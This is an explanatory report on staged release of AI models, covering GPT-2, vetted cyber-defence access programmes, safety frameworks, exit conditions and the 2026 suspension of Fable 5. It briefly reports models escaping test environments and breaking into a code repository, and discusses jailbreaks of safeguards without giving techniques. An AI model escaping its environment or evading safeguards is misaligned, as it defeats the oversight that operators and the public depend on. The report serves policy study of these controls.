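# Staged release of AI models: how evaluations and incident reports decide who gets access next

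## What staged release is and what it assumes

In a staged release, a developer gives a new AI model to a small group of people first and to larger groups later, deciding before each stage whether to widen access. Between stages, the developer watches what the first users do, runs tests and fixes the problems it finds. The standard early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four steps over nine months of 2019. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release among the controls that developers should apply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes it. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one of the code's safety measures is to start with registered users and open access further after successful monitoring.

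Whether a stage was successful is hard to judge. A month without complaints may mean that the model is harmless, that few people used it, or that the harm happened where nobody was looking.

An invented example can illustrate six terms used in this report. A bank gives fifty of its clerks an AI assistant that drafts letters to customers. This is a *stage*, a level of access defined by who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Opening the assistant to every branch is a *promotion*, a move to a wider stage. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits harm, here a filter meant to stop any letter containing another customer's account number. If the filter misses account numbers written out in words, that is a *defect*, a property of the model or its safeguards that can cause harm. The defect exists from the first day, even if no one ever finds it. An *incident* is an event in which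 a defect or a misuse causes harm or comes close to it, such as when a letter goes out with another customer's account number or a clerk spots the number just before posting. An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, the bank might run five hundred prepared requests and count the letters that leak a number.

The defect in the filter can go months without causing an incident. When it does cause one, the customer may throw the letter away, and the people who decide on promotion then never hear of the incident.

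### The usual sequence

There is no standard list of stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release as one of the levels in between. Today, developers commonly give access first to their own staff, then to vetted outside testers, a limited preview group, paying customers, and finally everyone. Some then publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that are needed to run it.

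Internal use is also a stage, though it is easy to overlook. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions of it. In one, only the developing organisation has access; in another, a few outside experts may have it too, which blurs the line between this stage and the testers' stage. The restriction can be temporary or permanent, so some models never leave this stage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

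Vetted testers are people the developer picks to examine the model, often security specialists or researchers, usually under a written agreement. In a limited preview, selected customers use the model for their own purposes. Up to and including general availability, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users reach it through a website or an API, a connection through which other programs send requests. Solaiman points out that this arrangement keeps the developer able to track activity, limit the rate of requests and revoke a user's access.

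Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the copies people download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the means of control it loses, including monitoring, rate limits, revocation and updated safeguards. They also cite experiments in which researchers stripped the safety training from published weights for a few hundred dollars or less, so an evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about altered copies. Developers don't always choose when weights become public. Solaiman reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

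### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision. In a May update, it introduced the phrase "staged release", defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage.

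The steps differed in model size, measured in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates and sizes, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) gives the proportions for the three smaller versions.

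| Month in 2019 | Version published | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million | half |
| November | 1.5 billion | all of it |

(Early documents call the two smallest versions 117M and 345M; OpenAI later explained that it had miscounted.)

The full model went through fewer stages than the table suggests. In February only OpenAI had it. OpenAI began sharing it with outside partners in May, and in November anyone could download it. It had no hosted preview or paying customers, and public use of the smaller versions took the place of those stages.

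Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and skilled, well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers, known as "advanced persistent threats". OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found only a few explicit plans and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that groups in the top tier are hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them.

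Four research partners supplied a different kind of evidence. Cornell University studied how readers respond to generated disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect the model's output. OpenAI's standard agreement required each partner to report every four weeks and to share any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

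In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Neither changed it, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." It added that it could not be aware of all threats and that motivated actors could build such a model themselves.

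Critics mainly objected that others could replicate the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open version, thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. These objections concern staging as a way to gain time. They don't address whether the nine months produced good evidence about the model, which is what matters for promotion to the next stage.

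Developers who stage a release now mostly keep the weights on their own servers and open the same model to more users and uses, as in the 2026 releases, instead of publishing larger and larger versions.

### Two assumptions

OpenAI's statement about misuse supports a wider release only if harm at the narrower stage would have been noticed. That assumption seems fair for forum users who boast about their plans, but OpenAI itself disclaimed it for state-backed groups. For a competent individual who tells nobody, a test of the assumption happened to be under way in the week before the final release.

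*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes a test by the researcher Max Weiss. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, he had a program generate and submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-insurance proposal to Medicaid.gov, a US government website. In a message to a W3C mailing list, he confirmed that he had used GPT-2 and filtered its output, and said the preparation had taken about a week. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the generated text made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. At some point the site blocked one of the addresses he was using, but submissions from the others continued undetected until Weiss withdrew the comments himself. He also showed 26 comments to 108 people who had passed a test in spotting machine-written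 text. They sorted human from machine correctly 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

This was research, not an attack, and we cannot infer from a single case how many real attackers there were. But it shows that someone could use GPT-2 in bulk on a government website, in a way close to what OpenAI had feared, without anyone raising the alarm. OpenAI's post of 5 November does not mention it. If Weiss had been hostile and kept quiet, OpenAI could have written the same sentence in good faith.

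The other assumption is that the narrow stage resembles the wider one. With GPT-2 this had to hold for the model as well as for the users, since OpenAI meant to use findings from smaller versions to guide what it did with larger ones. OpenAI had all four versions in house and could check this, with mixed results. Readers in the Cornell study gave the text of the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the scores differed little between the last two. Tests for gender, racial and religious bias found no significant difference between the two largest versions, but the largest responded differently to prompts in Bangla. Larger versions were also harder to detect. A simple detector recognised the output of the smallest version with 88% accuracy and that of the largest with 74%, where guessing would give 50%, so judging from the smallest version, released in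 February, would have made websites too optimistic about detecting GPT-2's text. Solaiman and colleagues also found that training a detector on the output of small versions made it worse at classifying the output of large ones.

There is much less data on the users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) cautions that staged release "may not illuminate all possible model use cases" and proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly because testers may fear losing their access if they share unflattering results. Now that stages differ mainly in who the users are, staged release depends mostly on the half of the assumption that concerns users. A few hundred vetted testers will not ask everything that millions of strangers ask, and a fraudster who gets into a preview has good reason to behave until the public launch.

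### Three grounds for promotion

A developer can promote a model because it passed its tests, because nobody reported problems, or because people looked for problems and either found none or fixed those they found. Each of these grounds can miss a hidden defect in a different way. In the bank example, the assistant passes its tests if all five hundred prepared requests produce account numbers in digits. If customers throw away the misdirected letters, nobody reports the problem. A clerk told to break the filter might think of trying spelled-out numbers within an afternoon, or might never think of it. If she fails to break the filter, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard she tried and how skilled she is.

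OpenAI's November post gives test results as evidence for the first two of these claims but no evidence for the last. OpenAI wrote that credibility scores rose only slightly from the 774-million-parameter version to the full one, which made it more inclined to release the full version. The detection results were less favorable. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, but in November its best detector reached about 95%. OpenAI called this too low for a detector working alone, and released the model anyway. Its release posts don't give a score that would have stopped the release, so it is hard to say what passing would have meant.

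"No strong evidence of misuse" belongs to the second ground, the absence of reports. OpenAI made some effort to find misuse by reading forums, but this method depended on misusers talking where OpenAI could read them. How much the lack of reports shows also depends on how much the model was used.

The work at Middlebury came closest to a real search. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four sets of extremist texts, white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist, and found that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI reported this among its findings in November, in the same post that released the weights. It had no fix, because anyone who has the weights can repeat the training. OpenAI released them because it judged that the people likely to try this lacked the skill, that the benefits were real, and that others could build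 the same model anyway. That judgement may have been right, but it does not satisfy the third ground, which requires the developer to fix the problems the search finds.

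## Defining the stages and the conditions for moving up

To set up a stage, a developer must decide whom to admit, which capabilities to withhold, which safeguards to apply, how long the stage lasts, who decides on promotion, and what evidence that person needs. The *exit condition* is the evidence, specified in writing beforehand, that the developer must show before a model leaves the stage.

Outsiders often cannot see how a developer has made these choices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Seven disclosed their stages of release, and seven disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which a company considers a risk too high or calls for extra checks. A fairly loose description of the stages could earn the point. In Google's description, deployment "may start with testing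 internally", then moves to trusted outside testers and a small portion of users, with tests along the way "to ensure mitigations are working as intended before we expand". The description does not specify group sizes, durations or which test results would stop the expansion.

### Whom to admit first

A developer could first open a new model to a random one per cent of its ordinary users. Their requests would be roughly the same as everyone else's later, so the developer would learn which everyday requests the model handles badly. But if the model is good at breaking into computers, one per cent of a large public may include people who want to use it for that. Google and OpenAI have both given their specialised cybersecurity models to vetted defenders first.

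Google opened its Fairwind Program in September 2026 to offer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing security flaws. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, lists the groups that get access first: governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as healthcare and energy networks, and companies whose software millions of others depend on. The program had more than 650 partners at launch. Under the admission rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs a background check on each organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation may give the model only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers attack a system with permission to find its weak points). It must track which employees use the model, protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins,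 and not share or resell access.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers: Blue, for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Red, for advanced work such as writing exploits (working methods of using a flaw to break in). OpenAI's rules as of late November 2026 let adults apply for Blue as individuals but limit Red applications to organisations. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had described both tiers as available to "approved individuals and organizations". OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how far the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission, and nobody may build Daybreak access into a product for their own customers.

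| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
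| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The table shows that one model can be at several stages at once. For example, members of the public and Red customers can both use GPT-6 Astra, but with different safeguards.

GPT-6 Cyber had a further release stage within Red. CNA reported on 5 November 2026 that OpenAI had released it to select Red customers and would extend it to all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks". On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer. In late November, the rules still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

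Vetting keeps out most people who would misuse the model, and the developer knows the names of those it admits. Giving defenders access first also lets them repair their systems before attackers have similar tools, a period Flynn calls an "adaptation window". These are good reasons to begin with defenders, but neither has to do with learning about the model.

Screening users limits what the developer can learn from them. Members of a hospital's security team have permission for what they do, could lose their jobs for misuse, and have an employer who logs their requests. If they cause no incidents for three months, the developer has learned little about attackers, or about a teenager who asks the model to get into a friend's account. A random sample of the public would show what the teenager does, but it would probably miss rare attackers too. If one person in 10,000 would use the model to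 attack strangers, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no such person.

Vetted users also do little to test the public's safeguards. With Daybreak switched on, they get fewer refusals on the models their tier covers, so they seldom encounter the filters that ordinary users will face. A lack of incidents among vetted users is therefore no evidence that those filters work.

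Penetration testers are well placed to reveal how the model itself behaves. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of an online code repository. Nobody had to misuse a model for that to happen. A penetration tester who gives a model long tasks and real tools may see it stray beyond the systems she is allowed to test, and she has the skill to notice.

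The strength of the developer's evidence therefore depends on who would get access next. Select Red customers resemble other Red customers fairly closely, so their experience is reasonable evidence for extending GPT-6 Cyber to the rest of the tier, but poor evidence for opening it to the public. A developer planning a public launch could also give a small group of ordinary users access with the full safeguards, at the same time as the defenders, and pay skilled testers to act as the attackers whom vetting keeps out.

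Google and OpenAI also differ in how many defenders they admit. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Admitting more users leads to more varied use and helps defenders who do not work for a ministry or a bank. It also creates more accounts that someone could steal or obtain by lying. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain that the limits on what Blue members may do once admitted put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

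### What to withhold, and behind which safeguards

A developer can withhold a whole model or only some of its abilities, and OpenAI has done both. It gives only approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. It released GPT-6 Astra to a broad public, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model acknowledges that the company had rated it at the highest level of its own scale for cyber risk. At launch, Astra's safeguards blocked requests to create exploits, an ability that OpenAI planned to give Daybreak users later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A member of the public could therefore gain this dangerous ability through a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). A jailbreak would not give anyone access to GPT-6 Cyber, though a stolen account might.

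Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add outer filters that screen requests. In an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the outer filters. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The outer filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model refused anyway. Blue is meant for other work, where the filters may matter more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

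A developer that withholds an ability will have little evidence about how the model behaves with it when it later decides to grant it. For example, OpenAI would learn very little about Astra with exploit writing from six months of running Astra without it. OpenAI would have to start gathering that evidence on the day it enabled the ability.

Some safeguards apply to accounts and others to how people use the model. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Customers can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses approved in advance. When OpenAI described trusted access for the earlier GPT-5.5, it said it would still block even vetted users from some activities, including stealing credentials and exploiting other people's systems.

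Tight safeguards make a narrow stage safer, but they also make its results harder to interpret. If the developer reviews every risky action by hand during a preview and stops doing so at launch, the lack of incidents in the preview may be due to the reviewers. The simplest remedy is to run the last weeks of a stage with the safeguards planned for the next one, while few people have access.

### How long a stage lasts

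Neither programme has a fixed length. Flynn writes that Google will expand partner access but gives no date or condition, and OpenAI's "coming weeks" for GPT-6 Cyber is a forecast. A fixed period would be easy to plan around and check, but it would also let a model move to the next stage after a month in which hardly anyone used it.

Counting *exposure*, the amount of use a model has had, avoids this problem. Exposure is measured in tasks, where a task is one piece of work that a user gives the model. The count has to distinguish kinds of work, because a hundred thousand code reviews are weak evidence about exploit writing. Some calendar time must also pass, because harm can take weeks to surface. For example, a company may discover a break-in long after the task that caused it. Outsiders can seldom check exposure, since Wan and colleagues found no company that publishes detailed statistics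 on how much people use its flagship model.

If the purpose is to give defenders a head start, the natural measure is repairs, rather than days or tasks. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and had disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux. A developer could keep a model at the narrow stage until users can install fixes for, say, nine in ten of such flaws. It would need to define "fixed" carefully, since CNA reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, while The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, reported that the flaws had all been patched.

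### Who decides

The developer usually decides when a model moves to the next stage. It knows the model best, sees the usage data and can act within hours. But it also earns money from a wider release, and people who want that money may take part in the decision. One safeguard is to give the decision, or at least a veto, to someone whose work does not depend on the launch date.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found the policies unclear about who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores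 measure only what companies wrote down, so a company may have better arrangements in practice.

Governments can take part too, and competitors can have an indirect influence. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners after discussing national security risks with the US government, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not rise. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk relative to one another, they could all lower their standards at the same time.

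### What the safety frameworks require

The policies that Stelling and colleagues scored are called safety frameworks. In them, companies set out how they test for severe risks and how they respond. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes and compares the same companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must also have these safeguards during development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy paired each capability threshold with required safeguards meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels,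 at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. All three companies commit to halting deployment if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards are in place.

These rules make wider deployment depend on the model's capabilities and the quality of its safeguards. None of them sets a minimum duration, a minimum exposure or a maximum number of incidents. These limits are also absent from the nine elements that METR found to be common across frameworks. The closest element is the timing and frequency of evaluations. However, a list of common elements could miss a limit that only one company sets, and METR's comparison dates from December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3, and OpenAI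 was preparing a new version of its own in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

As METR quotes them, the core rules also treat deployment as a single event, whether it is a preview for fifty customers or a launch to millions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its recommendation, comes closer to a rule for widening access. Under it, a developer would run a lighter evaluation each time it gave new teams access to a model under development, and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. It would then repeat the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

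### Writing an exit condition

To bind its decision to widen access, a developer needs a condition based on a number or an observable event, fixed in advance. If the condition is "when safeguards are robust", two honest people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether it has been met, and no result would settle the matter. "Sufficiently minimize" has the same weakness. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, and reports on how well its safeguards work. Such reports help readers judge a decision after it is made, but they don't bind it.

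In METR's template, for example, a model reaches the capability threshold for the higher cyber risk tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, attack problems that take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with access to the model could test whether it does.

The example below is invented, including its figures. In it, a developer wants to extend access to a cyber model from 20 selected organisations to all approved ones. A real developer would have to derive the figures from how much harm it is prepared to risk.

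*The developer will open the model to all approved organisations once every item below holds for one unchanged version of the model and its safeguards. Any change restarts the count.*

1. *Tests.* In 10,000 test tasks that offer the model a way to leave its authorised targets, it does so at most 10 times.
2. *Exposure.* At least 15 of the 20 organisations have used the model, for at least 200,000 tasks in total. At least 20,000 of those tasks involve writing exploits.
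3. *Time.* At least 30 days have passed since the model reached those totals.
4. *Incidents.* The developer knows of no incident in which the model or a user entered a system without permission. It knows of at most three lesser incidents and has explained each in writing.
5. *Reporting.* The developer has staged 40 mock incidents without warning the people who handle reports. At least 36 reached the person who decides on promotion within three days.
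6. *Search.* An outside team has spent 400 hours attacking the safeguards, with the same access as the new users, and has found no way to make the model attack a stranger's system.
7. *Decision.* The head of safety decides, and a named person outside the product team can veto. If the items do not all hold within 120 days, the model goes back to internal use.

On its own, item 4 could be met by a developer that simply received no incident reports. Items 2 and 3 ensure that incidents had a chance to happen and be noticed, and item 5 tests whether reports of them would have reached the developer. Item 6 makes up for the absence of attackers, whom vetting excluded.

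Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in ExploitGym Honeypot, which measures something close to item 1, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Over 10,000 tasks, those rates would mean about 7 breaches for the newer model and about 551 for the older one, so under the specimen's limit of ten, the newer model would pass and the older would fail. But that limit was chosen with both results already known, which would make it worthless as an exit condition for either model, because a limit constrains a developer only if it is set before the test.

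Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework, as quoted by METR, because they offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. A numerical threshold can also be badly wrong, and a team that knows the number may train the model specifically for the test. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but point out that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave outsiders with little to check.

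The law may also push companies towards looser wording. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A commitment to "robust" performance is much harder to violate than a limit of "at most 10". Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring a numerical condition but letting the developer override it with a published reason. The developer would keep its flexibility, and outsiders could count how often it used the override.

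## What four releases of 2026 relied on

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a model with strong hacking skills to a small group, then released that model or a close relative to the public. The public releases were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. We can use the companies' statements and the news coverage to reconstruct what evidence the companies gave for wider access and how much of it came from the restricted stage.

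### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In early April, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the members were eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. In the announcement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, it said its eventual goal was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale. As Anthropic restated the condition in June, it first had to develop safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This was an exit condition of a sort, since Anthropic announced it beforehand, but it contained no number or observable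 event.

The partners used the model to search their own code for security flaws. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They may have used the model heavily. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the preview's price of $125 per million (a token is a word or part of a word). Neither of Anthropic's posts said how much the partners had used the model or how many flaws they had fixed. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) put the new total at around 200 organisations.

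This stage gave defenders a head start, and Anthropic learned from it how good the model was at finding flaws. Anthropic could learn much less about misuse by the public, because the partners were vetted.

Anthropic's statements about the safeguards changed quickly in the weeks before the launch. In late May, it wrote that models this capable needed stronger cyber safeguards before a general release and that it was making swift progress. On 2 June, it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" these safeguards. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

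The work behind the release was probably less abrupt than the announcements. Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks. "Yet to develop" may have meant "unfinished". But readers of the announcements could not tell how close Anthropic was, because it had not said what test result would show the safeguards were ready.

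Anthropic also had a reason to hurry, because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and thought those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had used a similar argument for releasing GPT-2. The argument is about the risk of waiting, not whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were also different models. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and replaced Mythos Preview for trusted partners. The model used during the two months of restricted access was therefore a predecessor with different safeguards. Fable 5 itself had a narrow stage with early customers, but the feedback Anthropic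 described from it was about performance. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that the model had done a two-month code migration in a day.

The case for releasing Fable 5 rested on tests of its safeguards, mainly new *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier detects one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

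Other tests did involve evasion. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail. Here they looked mainly for a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Outside participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding one. Another outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

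The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. Anthropic disclosed this at launch but still released Fable 5. It wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. To help do this, it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days. The decision to release Fable 5 therefore depended partly on monitoring whose effectiveness would only become clear after the release.

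### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. This was in effect a *rollback*, which returns users to an earlier model or a narrower stage.

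Amazon researchers had found the flaw behind the order, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms their role. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that they alerted US officials. Amazon's cloud division had been using Mythos Preview since April, but that use could not have tested the safeguards introduced in Fable 5.

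Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected to the recall. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that it gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere, and that no one had disclosed to Anthropic a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm.

The claim that the jailbreak was narrow is consistent with the earlier tests. The testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, so their results did not rule out narrower ones, and the Amazon researchers had not found a universal one. Anthropic also explained that its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the jailbreak had only reached into this margin. That would make the defect minor, but the safeguards had still let through requests they were supposed to stop.

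Anthropic gave the same problems to other models to show that the jailbreak added little. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. This is fairly strong evidence that these outputs were not dangerous. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers reported, which may not be everything their method could produce.

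The weakest of the three arguments is that no harm had been disclosed. The model had been public for only three days, and a criminal with a working jailbreak would have had no reason to tell Anthropic. Anthropic did not rely on this argument alone, and used it to oppose a withdrawal rather than to justify wider access.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and other news reports repeated the figure. It covers only that technique, and unknown ones may succeed more often. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried the known technique 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough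 to help an attacker.

The new classifier also made the model less useful. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the classifier rejects harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, had examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures from their tests.

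Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which technical or policy changes had addressed the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. A better classifier would not obviously resolve that concern, since Fable 5 returned to users in every country. If the department was worried about the jailbreak instead, the government had accepted a fix for a defect that Anthropic considered minor.

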